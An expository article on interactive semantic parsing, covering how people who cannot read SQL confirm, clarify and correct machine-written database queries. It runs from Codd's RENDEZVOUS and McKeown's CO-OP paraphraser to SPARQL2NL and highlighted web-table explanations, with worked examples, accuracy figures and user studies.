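# Interactive semantic parsing: how people who cannot read SQL confirm, clarify and correct machine-written queries

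## Why people must check queries they cannot read

A semantic parser translates a sentence into an executable query or program. The most studied kind turns a question in ordinary language, such as "How many orders shipped last month?", into a query in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of databases. Researchers call this task text-to-SQL. It matters most to non-expert users, who know what they want to ask but can neither write nor read the query.

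Parsers make errors, and often only the person who asked the question knows what it meant. Interactive semantic parsing, a line of research about fifty years old, brings this person into the translation. The system presents an interpretation (one precise sense of the question), and the person accepts, corrects or rejects it, or picks another. Some systems ask a clarifying question first, or decline to answer. AI safety researchers study a wider version of this problem under the name scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise machine output they could not check unaided.

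### Tables, joins and one short query

A relational database stores data in tables. Each row describes one thing, each column holds one property of it, and tables refer to one another through shared values, usually identification numbers. For example, a firm might have three departments, with two employees in Sales, one in Legal and none in Archive. One table in its database lists the departments.

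| id | name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sales |
| 2 | Legal |
| 3 | Archive |

Another lists the employees.

| id | name | department_id |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Ana | 1 |
| 12 | Ben | 1 |
| 13 | Chloe | 2 |

Someone asks, "How many employees does each department have?" The names of the departments are in one table and the people in the other, so the query needs a join, an operation that pairs rows of one table with matching rows of another. A parser might produce this:

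```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(employees.id)
FROM departments
JOIN employees ON employees.department_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.id, departments.name
```

The query is easiest to read aloud with its first line last. `FROM departments` starts with the list of departments. `JOIN employees ON ...` pairs each department with every employee whose department number equals that department's id. With the data above, this gives three pairs: Sales with Ana, Sales with Ben, and Legal with Chloe. `GROUP BY ...` sorts the pairs into piles, one per department. `SELECT ...` returns the department's name and the number of employees for each pile, which gives Sales 2 and Legal 1.

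Archive has vanished. No employee matches it, so the join forms no pair for it, and without a pair there is no pile to count. SQL's default join, the inner join, always drops unmatched rows in this way. An outer join keeps them. Here it takes one extra word, `LEFT` in front of `JOIN`: Archive then stays in the list with an empty space where an employee would be, `COUNT(employees.id)` skips the empty space, and the answer becomes Sales 2, Legal 1, Archive 0. (If the parser had written `COUNT(*)`, which counts rows and not employees, Archive would have come out with one employee it does not have.)

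The word "each" favours the outer join, and a manager deciding which department to close would want to see the zero. But both queries run without errors, and "the number of employees in each department" is a fair description of either. This is a problem for any system that relies on verbalization, a description in ordinary language generated from the query itself. Readers can tell the two queries apart only if the description covers what happens to departments without employees. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) built software that describes queries this exactly. Its descriptions have to cover unmatched rows, missing values and ties as well as the filters and formulas, and a busy person might not read all of that.

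Running both queries and comparing the results may not help either. If Archive hired a single clerk, both queries would return the same table. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *ParSEval* that testing on one fixed database often misses errors that appear only under particular conditions in the data, such as duplicates or empty values.

### Mistakes, ambiguous questions and unanswerable ones

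If the manager's question plainly covers all three departments, it has only one reasonable meaning, and the inner join is a mistake that a better parser would have avoided.

No improvement in parsing can remove an ambiguity in the question itself. "Which is the largest department?" could be about staff or about budget. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, found a question of this kind in a public test set. It concerned the "most popular" state for the distribution of commodities, which could mean the state with the most records or the one with the largest volume of goods. Only the person who asked can settle that, unless the system returns both answers. (Parsers also settle smaller open choices about how to compute a number, often without mentioning them.)

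Other questions are clear but need data that the database does not hold. For example, a user might ask, "How many employees did each department have in 2019?", but the table above lists only current staff. The parser should decline to answer, but one designed always to return something may well return today's headcount.

A parser can return a wrong answer even when the question is clear and the data can answer it. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give an example modelled on cases they have met in practice. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. A sensible query counts the rows whose location column names that state and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago and now records the state in the prefix of each site's identifier.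 The parser could not have detected this from the column names. A person who knows the organisation might see at once that 2 is far too low, even without knowing SQL.

All of these can end in a silent error, where a wrong query runs and returns a plausible answer, so nothing on the screen shows the mistake. Xu and colleagues observe that for people who do not read the SQL, a query that crashes is the safe case, because the failure is visible. Even people who know SQL still have to check. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) compared a tool based on GPT-4o with hand-written SQL among twenty people who knew the language. Most of the wrong answers failed silently, and the people using the tool spent their time checking its queries against what they had meant. Ipeirotis and Zheng leave open how people without SQL would do that checking.

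### How often the parsers are right

Three public test sets, or benchmarks, recur throughout this research. WikiSQL contains questions about one table at a time. Spider has more than 10,000 questions over 200 databases, and many of the questions require joining tables. BIRD is harder and closer to office work. Its project page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 large databases, whose values often keep their original "dirty" format. Systems are usually scored on execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as a reference query written by the benchmark's annotators.

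Execution accuracy can accept wrong queries and reject correct ones. Alrashed and colleagues describe a BIRD question about the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia, whose reference query counts rows instead of distinct cities. The two numbers are the same for Orange County, so either query is scored as correct. For Loudoun County, the same method would count 36 rows, although there are 16 cities. In another benchmark, the reference query for a question about fires in North Carolina looks up New York, so a parser that correctly looks up North Carolina is marked wrong. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had SQL experts audit an official 500-question sample of BIRD. The audit found errors, including ambiguous questions, in 52.8% of the sample. When Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested sixteen systems, one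 system's score rose from 62% to 81%.

Even with that caution, scores have clearly risen. GPT-4 scored 54.89% on BIRD's hidden test in July 2023. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best leaderboard score had reached 82% by late August 2026. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%. Zhu, Jin and colleagues also trained a model that passes this human score when it takes a majority vote among sixteen attempts, but they tested it on an expert-corrected sample of BIRD, while the human score comes from the original benchmark.

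The score also depends heavily on the questions. Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026), in *LuthorSQL*, ran Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that could explore the database before answering. It got 77.26% of 796 BIRD questions right, and 97.36% of 227 easier questions about databases published after its training data ended. Each BIRD question comes with an expert-written hint, which ordinary users do not supply. Some organisations will also not pay for a frontier model on every query, and the small model that Memon and colleagues built to run on a company's own hardware scored 68.03% on BIRD's hidden test. A user could therefore have a parser that is right about two times in three or one that is right about nineteen times in twenty, and cannot tell which from a single answer.

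### Confirmation as a detector

The simplest safeguard is confirmation, in which the user accepts or rejects an interpretation before relying on its answer. The user can mistakenly accept a wrong query or reject a correct one.

Three numbers describe the situation. Let *p* be the parser's accuracy, the share of its queries that are right. Let *a* be the share of right queries that the user accepts. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong queries that the user rejects. Out of all queries, a fraction *pa* is right and accepted. A fraction (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) is wrong and accepted anyway. So the share of accepted answers that are right is

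*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

Suppose the parser is right 85% of the time, and the user accepts 95% of the right queries and rejects half of the wrong ones. Then about 91.5% of the accepted queries are right, since 0.8075 / (0.8075 + 0.075) ≈ 0.915. The table compares this case with a better parser and a slightly more suspicious user, for 10,000 questions each.

| | *p* = 0.85, *a* = 0.95, *c* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.95, *a* = 0.9, *c* = 0.5 |
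|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 8,075 | 8,550 |
| Right, rejected | 425 | 950 |
| Wrong, accepted | 750 | 250 |
| Wrong, rejected | 750 | 250 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 91.5% | 97.2% |
| Share of rejections that are false | 36% | 79% |

With the better parser, about four in five rejected queries are correct, because so few wrong queries are left to reject. A system that took every "no" as proof of an error and switched to another candidate query would usually discard a correct one. People may also object less often once they learn that their objections are mostly mistaken, and then *c* would fall too.

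The formula is easier to think about in odds. Confirmation multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *a* / (1 − *c*). This factor is 1.9 and 1.8 in the two cases above, and it cannot exceed 2 if the user catches only half of the wrong queries. Raising the catch rate to 0.9 in the first case increases the factor to 9.5, which makes about 98% of the accepted answers right. If a user clicks "yes" on 95% of queries, whether they are right or wrong, the factor is exactly 1, so the accepted answers are no more likely to be right than unchecked ones.

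The same formula applies to automatic checkers, which are no easy substitute for the user. Alrashed and colleagues measured three checkers, all built on the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Requiring a query to pass all three caught 64% of wrong queries but also rejected 33% of right ones. At those rates, with *p* = 0.85, 91.3% of accepted answers are right, about the same as for the half-attentive user in the first case, but far more good answers are lost. The true loss is probably smaller, since many of the "right" queries that the checkers rejected were faulty references. Venkat and Anjali tested a gate that passes an answer if at least four of five sampled answers agree and no further check raises an alarm. On Spider, 95.7% of the passed answers were right, against 92.6% of all answers, as judged by a language model. The gate therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about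 1.8. Agreement among samples cannot expose a misreading that the model repeats every time, so the person who asked can still help catch such errors.

However, *c* can change even for the same user. It depends on which errors the parser makes, so a catch rate measured with an old parser may not carry over to a new one whose remaining errors are subtler. It depends even more on what the user sees. If the screen shows only "the number of employees in each department", even a careful reader cannot tell that the Archive row is missing, so the catch rate for that error is zero. If the screen also shows the result, someone who remembers Archive will notice the gap in a firm with three departments, but probably not in one with four hundred. Much of the research aims to give people something better to judge or to spare them the judgement. Designers have tried paraphrases to confirm, clarification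 questions, corrections in the user's own words, step-by-step displays, the results of rival queries on a tiny database, answers to several interpretations at once, abstention, and parsers that learn from their users' verdicts.

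## RENDEZVOUS and CO-OP: confirming questions in the 1970s and 1980s

Confirmation is almost as old as the relational database. Edgar F. Codd of IBM proposed the relational model in 1970 and published *Seven Steps to Rendezvous with the Casual User* in 1974. His casual user, roughly the non-expert user of later research, turns to a database now and then and will not learn a query language for it. In the blog essay *Codd's Dream*, jpmonteiro quotes Codd's warning that designers should not assume the user "remembers anything he may have learned" in previous sessions. Boyce and Chamberlin, the inventors of SQL, recommended their language in 1974 to accountants, engineers, architects and urban planners, but thought that natural language or menus would suit infrequent users better.

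Codd's seven steps are decisions for whoever designs the system:

1. Use a simple data model, such as tables.
2. Translate the English into a high-level logical language.
3. Clarify the request in a dialogue of limited scope.
4. Restate the query to the user in the system's own words.
5. Keep the wording of the query separate from the search of the data.
6. Fall back on multiple-choice questions when free text fails.
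7. Let users define new terms.

The fourth and fifth steps together serve as confirmation, because the system restates the user's question before it searches the database. RENDEZVOUS, which Codd's group built on this plan, did not run the query until the user accepted its interpretation.

The group got a version running, which Codd, Arnold and colleagues (1978), in *RENDEZVOUS Version 1*, called an experimental system for "query formulation". Another IBM report, *Casting the Rendezvous Analyzer Rules into Augmented Transition Network Form* (1978), describes how the system's English analyzer moved to a different kind of grammar, along with a compiler for that grammar. The larger hope, that casual users could write as they speak, remained a proposal. Copestake and Sparck Jones (1990), in *Natural language interfaces to databases*, still judged it far beyond the state of the art to build an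 interface that accepted nearly unrestricted language, supported inexperienced users and moved easily between databases.

### From a vague request to a restatement

In one exchange with RENDEZVOUS, a user began by asking to "find certain projects" and added, in a second sentence, that pipes "were sent to them in Feb. 1975". The user did not say what to print about each project, such as its name, number or location. "Pipes" might be the name of one part in the database or a whole family of parts, and the system had to match "sent" to something the database recorded.

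The restatement at the end of the exchange fills these gaps. The system proposes to print "the name of every project" that received a shipment of "a part named pipe" during February 1975. A user who also wanted the parts listed as "tube" can see that they are missing and object.

*Paraphrasing Questions Using Given and New Information* (McKeown, 1983) gives this example and explains how RENDEZVOUS composed such sentences. The program used the formal query to fill in templates, which are prepared phrases with slots. One template supplied the opening, depending on whether the query was to find things, count them or establish that they exist. A table lookup supplied the names of the properties to print, and other templates described the conditions. Because the text was built from the formal query, it is a verbalization in the full sense, and a misreading in the query can show up in it. Codd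 wanted these texts to be unambiguous, easy to understand, discriminating and not misleading. McKeown objected that templates were laborious, because someone had to write them by hand for each database, and that phrases that were clear on their own could interact badly when the program put them side by side.

PLANES, a system for questions about US Navy aircraft records, shows what the clarifying stage of such a dialogue could look like. *The PLANES System* (1976), by Waltz, Finin and colleagues, cites Codd's paper for the aim of guiding users towards requests the system can understand. In one transcript, a user asks which Skyhawk aircraft logged less than ten hours, and PLANES asks for a time period. The user types a range ending in "Jule 1 '73". PLANES does not recognize "Jule", so it offers a numbered menu of June, July, or none of the above. The user types 2 and gets an answer.

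Users can answer the question about dates and choose from the menu without knowing anything about databases. But PLANES asked only about gaps it had detected. A parser that misreads a word without detecting a problem asks no question, so Codd's plan also needed the restatement at the end.

In 1976 PLANES restated requests in a form that was of little use to a casual user. After the words "I have understood your request as", the screen showed nested code beginning with `COUNT TIME`. Waltz and colleagues conceded that English would be easier to understand and planned to add it. A later version used English templates, but replies such as "The value of TOTAL FLIGHTS for plane SERIAL #3" still contained the database's column names. Checking a query before running it also saved machine time. For one question about flight hours, PLANES took about ten seconds to work out the query and seventeen more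 to search the data.

### Why repeating the question confirms nothing

McKeown wrote a paraphraser for CO-OP, a question-answering system that S. J. Kaplan developed at the University of Pennsylvania. She first described the paraphraser in *Paraphrasing Using Given and New Information in a Question-Answer System* (1979). CO-OP displayed a paraphrase before evaluating the question, so that the user could reword the question if the paraphrase was wrong. Users could also ask to see the parser's output and the formal query, but McKeown thought that beginners were unlikely to understand either, which would leave the paraphrase as their only check.

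The obvious method, turning the parser's internal representation back into English, may reproduce the original question. Her example is "Which students read books on computers dating from the '60s?" Either the books or the computers could date from the 1960s, and a 1980 book about 1960s computers counts only under the second interpretation. If the system repeats the sentence word for word, the user will say yes whichever interpretation the parser has chosen, so the catch rate for this error, as defined earlier, is zero.

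So a paraphrase has to differ from the question in a way that exposes the choice. McKeown took her method from linguists who distinguish given information, which a speaker assumes the listener already has, from new information. In a question to a database, the given part is what the user assumes the data contain. The new part includes what the user wants to find out and what the linguist Jan Firbas called the angle of the question. McKeown identified the angle with the phrases that narrow down the thing asked about.

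CO-OP puts the given part first, after the words "Assuming that". For the question about students, both possible paraphrases begin by assuming "that there are books on computers". A parenthesis follows, either "(those computers date from the '60s)" or "(those books date from the '60s)", and then the question of which students read them. In the original sentence, the date could apply to either noun. The paraphrase repeats the noun, so the reader can see which one the date applies to. McKeown made up this example to explain the method and did not run it on the system, whereas most of the other examples in her paper come from actual sessions.

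### How the grammar builds a paraphrase

The program's handling of "Which active users advised by Thomas Wirth work on projects in area 3?" shows the steps.

First it arranges the question as a tree with the main verb, "work on", at the top. The subject, "active users", goes on the left and the object, "projects", on the right. "Advised by Thomas Wirth" goes below the users, and "in area 3" below the projects.

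Then it divides the tree into three parts. The top level is the basic question, "Which active users work on projects?" The branch below the noun being asked about, here "users", narrows the question. The rest is given information, in this case that there are projects in area 3.

The program now turns each piece into a string of words. At the top level, it orders them as subject, verb, object. In the lower branches, it puts the noun before its modifying phrase, producing "projects in area 3" and "users advised by Thomas Wirth". It adds "Assuming that there are" before the first phrase and "Look for" before the second, and changes the later mention of "projects" to "those projects". The finished paraphrase begins with the assumption about projects, followed by the question of which active users work on them, and ends with the instruction to look for users advised by Thomas Wirth.

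A last set of rules, called transformations, corrects the word order. They matter most when the question is about the object of the verb. From a string equivalent to "programmers worked on which projects", the rules move "which projects" to the front and add the auxiliary "do" before the subject in the past tense, producing "Which projects did programmers work on?" Other rules turn "have no advisors" into "don't have advisors". Because all these rules are general English grammar, CO-OP needed no new templates for a new database, only a new lexicon and a new description of the tables.

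The method has gaps, some of which McKeown points out. If a question contains no relative clause, prepositional phrase or similar modifier, there is nothing to rearrange, and the paraphrase may be identical to the question. The program also doesn't replace words with synonyms. It would presumably return "Which department is largest?" unchanged, so the user could not tell whether the parser was comparing staff or budgets. Copestake and Sparck Jones describe a similar case from a university database. A user who asks about courses that "over eight students go to" may believe that the database records attendance, when it records only registration, and a paraphrase that keeps "go to" would not correct that belief.

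The paraphraser also works from the parser's analysis of the sentence, before CO-OP has searched the database. Its paraphrase can reveal that the parser attached a phrase to the wrong noun, but not that a later step looked up the wrong column. RENDEZVOUS had the advantage here, as do later verbalizers such as SPARQL2NL, which start from the query.

A misreading can be hard to notice even when it appears on the screen. CO-OP treated a phrase that modifies a verb as though it modified the verb's object. McKeown illustrates this with a hypothetical paraphrase of "Which programmers worked on oceanography projects in 1972?" In the paraphrase, "there were oceanography projects in 1972" is an assumption, and the question is which programmers worked on those projects. The year now applies to the projects instead of the work, so the answer would include a programmer who joined in 1975 if the project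 was already running in 1972. A user who skimmed the paraphrase could miss the change because all the expected words are there. McKeown considered this treatment adequate for CO-OP, and in many databases it would make no difference.

McKeown did not test whether casual users would notice incorrect parses, and left a trial with a large number of actual users to future work. Her evidence is that the paraphraser helped during development by making incorrect parses quick and easy to spot. But people debugging a parser are looking for its mistakes and know what kinds to expect.

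### When the answer is "none"

CO-OP also looked for users' mistakes. Suppose someone asks, "Which programmers in division 3 work on projects in oceanography?" and the database contains no oceanography projects. "None" is a correct answer, but it suggests that such projects exist and that nobody in division 3 works on them. A manager who believed this might try to assign someone to one.

Kaplan's system replied instead, "I don't know of any projects in oceanography." The user had wrongly assumed that such projects existed, and linguists call this kind of assumption an existential presupposition. CO-OP could find these presuppositions in the structure of the sentence, without a large store of knowledge about the subject. When the direct answer was negative, it found which presupposition was false and passed that part of its internal representation to McKeown's program, which put it into English.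 If the question had a positive answer without the failed condition, CO-OP suggested that version too. In this case it suggested asking about programmers in division 3 who work on any projects.

Such a reply can also expose a machine error. A user who knows that the oceanography projects exist learns from it that the system is searching in the wrong place or under the wrong name, which a bare "none" would have hidden. But the system gives this reply only when the result is empty, so a wrong count above zero, like the one for the chemical sites described earlier, would have prompted no correction.

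Users can also be mistaken about what a database could ever contain. Copestake and Sparck Jones imagine a user asking which course has more than one lecturer, when the database allows each course exactly one. A program can easily write a query for this, but the query will run and find nothing. They argue that the interface should recognise the conflict and explain the rule instead of running a query. This is an early argument for declining to answer a question, which systems such as PRECISE and TrustSQL later made a design rule.

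### Criticising an example

All these systems begin with a question the user has been able to put into words. *RABBIT* (Williams and Tou, 1982) starts from the observation that casual users often have only a vague idea of what they want. They may not know which properties the database records, or whether it calls a car red, crimson or rose. Williams and Tou built RABBIT at Xerox. It took no English sentences and instead used a method they called retrieval by reformulation, modelled on a theory that people search their own memory by forming a partial description and then using what comes to mind to improve it.

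The user of RABBIT starts with a partial description, for instance "computer", and the system displays one record that fits it. This record is probably the wrong one, but it gives the user something to criticise. It lists the manufacturer, cost, disk and so on in the database's own terms, and the user responds line by line. For "manufacturer: Xerox", the user can require it, prohibit it, or choose alternatives from a menu, so that the description becomes "Xerox, or Apple, or Atari". Another command shows narrower terms, and another opens a description within the description, for example of the disk. After any change, the user can request a new example. To keep the screen readable, RABBIT shows only properties that suit the description so far. If the description is "product", a computer appears with only its name, manufacturer and cost. Its disk and processor appear once the user has specified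 a computer.

Rejecting a paraphrase indicates only that something is wrong. Williams and Tou explicitly did not want RABBIT to guess what displeased the user, and its commands make the user point to the offending property. The example record also helps users understand the words in it, since "manufacturer: Xerox" in a computer's record shows that the manufacturer is a company and not a country.

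Examples are much better at revealing what a description wrongly includes than what it wrongly leaves out. The record for Sales does not show that Archive is missing from the results. RABBIT also listed the other matching records, which helped somewhat in spotting omissions. Williams and Tou found their experimental version promising, but reported no user study and wrote that only use by real users could show whether the method worked.

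### What users made of it

Harry Tennant carried out a proper evaluation of PLANES in 1980, which Thompson, Ross and colleagues, including Tennant, summarise in *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases* (1983). PLANES failed about a third of the time even on simple queries. Users had been trained in what it could do, but they quickly came to expect little of it and stopped trying more complex questions, many of which it could have handled. They also couldn't tell whether a failure came from their wording or from a concept the system lacked. The summary covers whether users could get answers but gives no rate at which they caught wrong ones.

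In *Improving the Human Factors Aspect of Database Interactions* (1978), Shneiderman reports a small experiment that compared questions in English with questions in a formal query language. People produced about equal numbers of valid queries either way, but those using English asked significantly more questions that the database could not answer. Shneiderman expected the ambiguities of English to drive designers into "long and tedious clarification dialogs". He also noted that a query with correct syntax will produce a reasonable-looking result, and asked how users would know that there was a bug.

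Restatement was meant to answer that question, but Thompson and colleagues doubted that it worked. They wrote that users have "some trouble comparing restatements with their original phrasing", and that people shown several paraphrases often have trouble choosing the one they want. They gave no figures for either claim, and they were promoting their own alternative, NLMenu. Its users built a sentence from menus that offered only words the grammar allowed next, so the system could parse every finished sentence and users could see what they could ask.

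Sentences could still be ambiguous. For example, a user could ask for courses that are prerequisites of computer science courses "and whose course credits is 3", without making clear which courses carry the three credits. NLMenu then displayed the sentence once for each interpretation, using numbers and indentation to show which conditions belonged together. This avoided the need for a paraphraser, but the user still had to compare two versions made of the same words. In an experiment on a related problem, how to combine "and" with "or", Thompson and colleagues found that people easily learned a fixed rule of precedence.

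In *Research in Natural Language Retrieval Systems*, Stohr, Turner and colleagues (1982) contrasted RENDEZVOUS and PLANES with systems that interpreted a request immediately and asked for clarification only when absolutely necessary, including INTELLECT, a commercial product, and USL, an experimental system from IBM in Heidelberg. They wrote that extensive clarification made correct interpretation easier, but slowed the interaction and required a program to generate language as well as one to understand it.

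INTELLECT echoed the request as a formal statement, and USL could print its SQL before running it. For "How many alumni have no donations?", the SQL counted the identifiers in one table that did not occur in another. Stohr and colleagues regarded printing the SQL as a form of clarification dialogue for users with some knowledge of the language, which excludes the casual user Codd had in mind. Occasionally USL found more than one valid parse, and it then ran a query for each and left the user to choose the correct result. Users don't have to read SQL to make that choice, but it helps only if they already have some idea of what the answer should be.

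## SPARQL2NL and web-table explanations: putting a query back into English

A description of the finished query can expose mistakes that a paraphrase of the question, such as CO-OP's, cannot. In *DBMSs Should Talk Back Too*, Ioannidis and Simitsis (2009) proposed that a database system translate its SQL back into ordinary language so that the person who asked could check it. Later researchers looked for methods more general than RENDEZVOUS's hand-written templates, but found that making the sentences readable conflicted with making them complete.

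### A query as a graph

In *Explaining Structured Queries in Natural Language*, Koutrika, Simitsis and Ioannidis (2010) represent a query as a graph. The nodes are the query's tables, columns and values, and the arrows between them are labeled in English. In a university database, the arrow from students to courses is labeled "have taken", and the arrow back is labeled "taken by". Templates turn parts of the graph into phrases. For example, the template "[table] whose [column] is [value]" produces "students whose class is 2011". The program can derive simple labels from the names in the database, and a designer then corrects or refines them.

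Their main example joins seven tables to list students of the class of 2011, the computer science courses they have taken, the instructors who teach those courses in spring, and the students' comments with a rating above 3. The description needs a subject, and SQL does not record whether the user was mainly interested in students or in courses. The program therefore picks, from the tables that supply the output, the one nearest the middle of the graph. The table farthest from Courses is nine steps away, compared with twelve for Students and fifteen for Comments or Instructors, so the description is about courses.

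Koutrika and colleagues wrote three procedures for walking through the graph. BST, the most literal, keeps the columns, joins and conditions apart. Its text for the example begins "Find the title of courses, the name of instructors", then gives the joins as "courses that are taught by instructors, are taken by students", and puts all the conditions in a second sentence. MRP puts conditions next to the things they apply to and breaks up long chains with phrases such as "these courses". TMT uses handwritten templates for whole stretches of the graph. One template expresses the path from students through courses to instructors as "have been in classes of".

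That phrase is shorter and more natural than the chain of joins, but it is not true of this query. The query links students to courses and courses to instructors without checking that the student took the course when that instructor taught it. A student who took a course in autumn with one professor would also appear next to another professor who teaches it in spring. The BST wording allows for such pairs. Whoever wrote the template assumed a connection that the SQL does not make, and readers cannot detect this from the smoother sentence.

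To compare the procedures, Koutrika and colleagues recruited a few SQL experts but no lay readers. In one set of tests, the experts rated texts for comprehensibility and naturalness, and TMT often scored higher than explanations that two other experts had written as first attempts. In another set, they read a text and tried to write the SQL it described, and BST did best. TMT made the gist easier to catch, but the experts had to work harder to recover the joins.

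For the department query in the opening section, BST would produce something like "Find the name of departments and the number of employees for departments that have employees". The clumsy ending is a useful hint that Archive is missing. A hand-written template would probably shorten this to "the number of employees in each department", which would lose the hint. But BST would not be reliable here either, because the graph has no special arrow for an outer join, so the corrected query might well get the same description.

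### SPARQL2NL on one query

SPARQL is the standard language for querying data stored as triples, statements with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Abraham Lincoln, birth place, Kentucky". DBpedia is a large collection of triples drawn from Wikipedia. In *Sorry, I don't speak SPARQL*, Ngonga Ngomo, Bühmann and colleagues (2013) introduced SPARQL2NL, which describes SPARQL queries in English for people who cannot read them. One of their reasons for building it was a question-answering system that found more than fifty interpretations of "What is the birth date of Li Ling?", including the birth date of a pole vaulter and the age of a sinologist. Each interpretation was a SPARQL query, so a lay user could not tell which result belonged to which Li Ling.

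Their running example looks for writers and surfers born after 1950. With the long identifiers shortened, it is roughly this:

```sparql
SELECT DISTINCT ?person ?label
WHERE {
  ?person a Person .
  { ?person occupation Writer } UNION { ?person occupation Surfing }
  ?person birthDate ?date .
  FILTER (?date > 1950)
  OPTIONAL { ?person label ?label . FILTER (lang(?label) = "en") }
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are blanks for the database to fill. Every line inside the outer brackets must be true at the same time, except that `UNION` allows either of two alternatives and `OPTIONAL` adds information only if it exists, in this case the person's name in English.

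SPARQL2NL first works out what kind of thing each blank stands for. It finds the line that makes `?person` a person, stores that fact and deletes the line, so the description can begin with "people". The label has no declared type and counts as a value. At this stage the program also flattens nested alternatives, so "A and (B or C)" becomes "A and B, or A and C". In theory this can make a query enormously longer, but no query in the benchmark took more than two seconds to describe.

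Next, the program turns each remaining triple into a small sentence. If the property is a noun, it uses a possessive, as in "?person's birth date is ?date". If the property is a verb, it writes a sentence like "?x writes ?y". Some property names, such as "crosses", could be either, so the program compares how often the word occurs as a noun and as a verb in WordNet, a dictionary database. With the better of two settings, it chose correctly for about 96% of the properties in the test queries, compared with 62% if it had called every property a noun. The program then joins the small sentences together after "This query retrieves" and "such that".

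This first draft is correct but hard to read. It contains "?person's occupation is Surfing or ?person's occupation is Writer", and it puts the birth date and the condition on it in separate clauses. The last stage merges the parts that clauses share. The two occupations become "Writer or Surfing". Because `?date` occurs nowhere else, the program removes it and attaches the condition "later than 1950" directly to the birth date. Finally, it replaces `?person` with "their". In the finished sentence, the request for distinct people "and their English label (if it exists)" is followed by the conditions on birth date and occupation.

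The words in brackets express `OPTIONAL`, SPARQL's counterpart to the outer join that the department query needed. They show the reader that people without an English label stay in the list. But the sentence doesn't show that a birth date is required, so a reader can't tell that writers without one in DBpedia are dropped from the results, as Archive was.

Simplifying can also remove information. SPARQL2NL drops "distinct" from some sentences because Ngonga Ngomo and colleagues thought they would sound more natural to lay readers without it. The omission is harmless in a query for Angela Merkel's birth name, but in a count, "distinct" determines whether the query counts the 16 cities of Loudoun County or the 36 rows that mention them.

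### How well people understood the descriptions

Ngonga Ngomo and colleagues tested SPARQL2NL on 200 benchmark queries about DBpedia in an online survey. Of the 115 participants, 39 called themselves SPARQL experts. The experts first compared descriptions with the original queries and rated the descriptions from 1 to 6, with averages of 5.31 for how well the text captured the query and 4.56 for how well it read.

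The experts then saw ten SPARQL queries, each with five possible answers and the facts behind them, and selected the answers that the query would return. The program had found the wrong answers by loosening the query, for instance by removing one condition. Afterwards all participants did the same task with other queries, shown only as English descriptions.

| Readers | What they read | Mistakes per question |
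|---|---|---|
| Experts | SPARQL | 0.18 |
| Experts | English | 0.28 |
| Everyone | English | 0.39 |

The last row includes the experts, and Ngonga Ngomo and colleagues give no separate figure for non-experts. If everyone answered the same number of questions, the 76 non-experts made about 0.45 mistakes per question, or about one wrong judgement in eleven. The experts were faster with the English than with the SPARQL, but less accurate.

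Almost all the mistakes came from two faulty descriptions, which misled people who were reading attentively. One used a passive form incorrectly, and the other lacked the word "also", which would have shown that both criteria had to hold. After fixing the program, Ngonga Ngomo and colleagues ran the test again with thirteen members of two research groups, who made 0.12 mistakes per question with the English and 0.07 with the SPARQL. The researchers did not repeat the test with lay readers, so their conclusion that non-experts can "reliably understand" the queries goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

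The survey also tested an easier task than confirming a query. Participants checked answers against a description they were given, whereas users of a parser must notice when the description differs from the question they have in mind, perhaps by a single word. The survey therefore does not measure how often users would catch a wrong query.

### Seven candidates and a highlighted table

Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, came closer to that situation. Their parser answered questions about single Wikipedia tables, and each rule it used to build a query had an English phrase attached. For "Greece held its last Olympics in what year?", one rule describes the values in column Year where Country is Greece, and another adds "maximum of" in front. The description is built alongside the query and has the same structure.

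Below the description, the user sees the table with three kinds of marking. Colour marks the cells that the query returns or uses in a calculation, a frame marks the cells it examined while running, and a lighter shade marks the columns involved. For a large table, the program shows a few sample rows, with at least one for each kind of marking.

An incorrect query can return the right answer, so the result alone can be misleading. For a question about the last year a football team belonged to the USL A-League, a correct query takes the latest year with that league and returns 2004. An incorrect candidate takes the earliest year among the rows with the highest value in the column for a cup competition, and also returns 2004. Someone who wanted to run the query again next season would need the correct one, and only the explanation would let them identify it.

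For the main study, Berant and colleagues recruited 35 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worked through 20 questions that other people had written. For each question, they saw explanations of the parser's seven best candidate queries in random order and marked the one they thought was right, or "None". Workers who saw the queries without explanations failed to identify the right ones.

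| Source of the query | Right, out of 700 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parser's first choice | 260 | 37.1% |
| Worker's choice | 312 | 44.6% |
| Worker's choice, or the parser's if the worker marked "None" | 341 | 48.7% |
| Ceiling: a right query was among the seven | 392 | 56.0% |

In 308 of the 700 cases, the list contained no correct query to pick. A longer list would hardly have helped. When Berant and colleagues checked 100 such failures, doubling the list to fourteen candidates produced a correct query for only five.

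The 44.6% figure understates how well the workers did. They made the right decision in 78.4% of cases, or about 549, picking a correct query in 312 and correctly marking "None" in the other 237. They rejected the whole list in about 77% of the cases where they should have. When they did choose a query, it was right between 72% and 81% of the time, depending on how often they marked "None" by mistake. The parser's own first choice was right 37% of the time.

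The combined method in the third row has the highest accuracy, but it loses much of this benefit because it always returns a query. It would replace all 237 correct rejections with wrong queries to gain 29 right ones. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, it is better to accept the users' "None".

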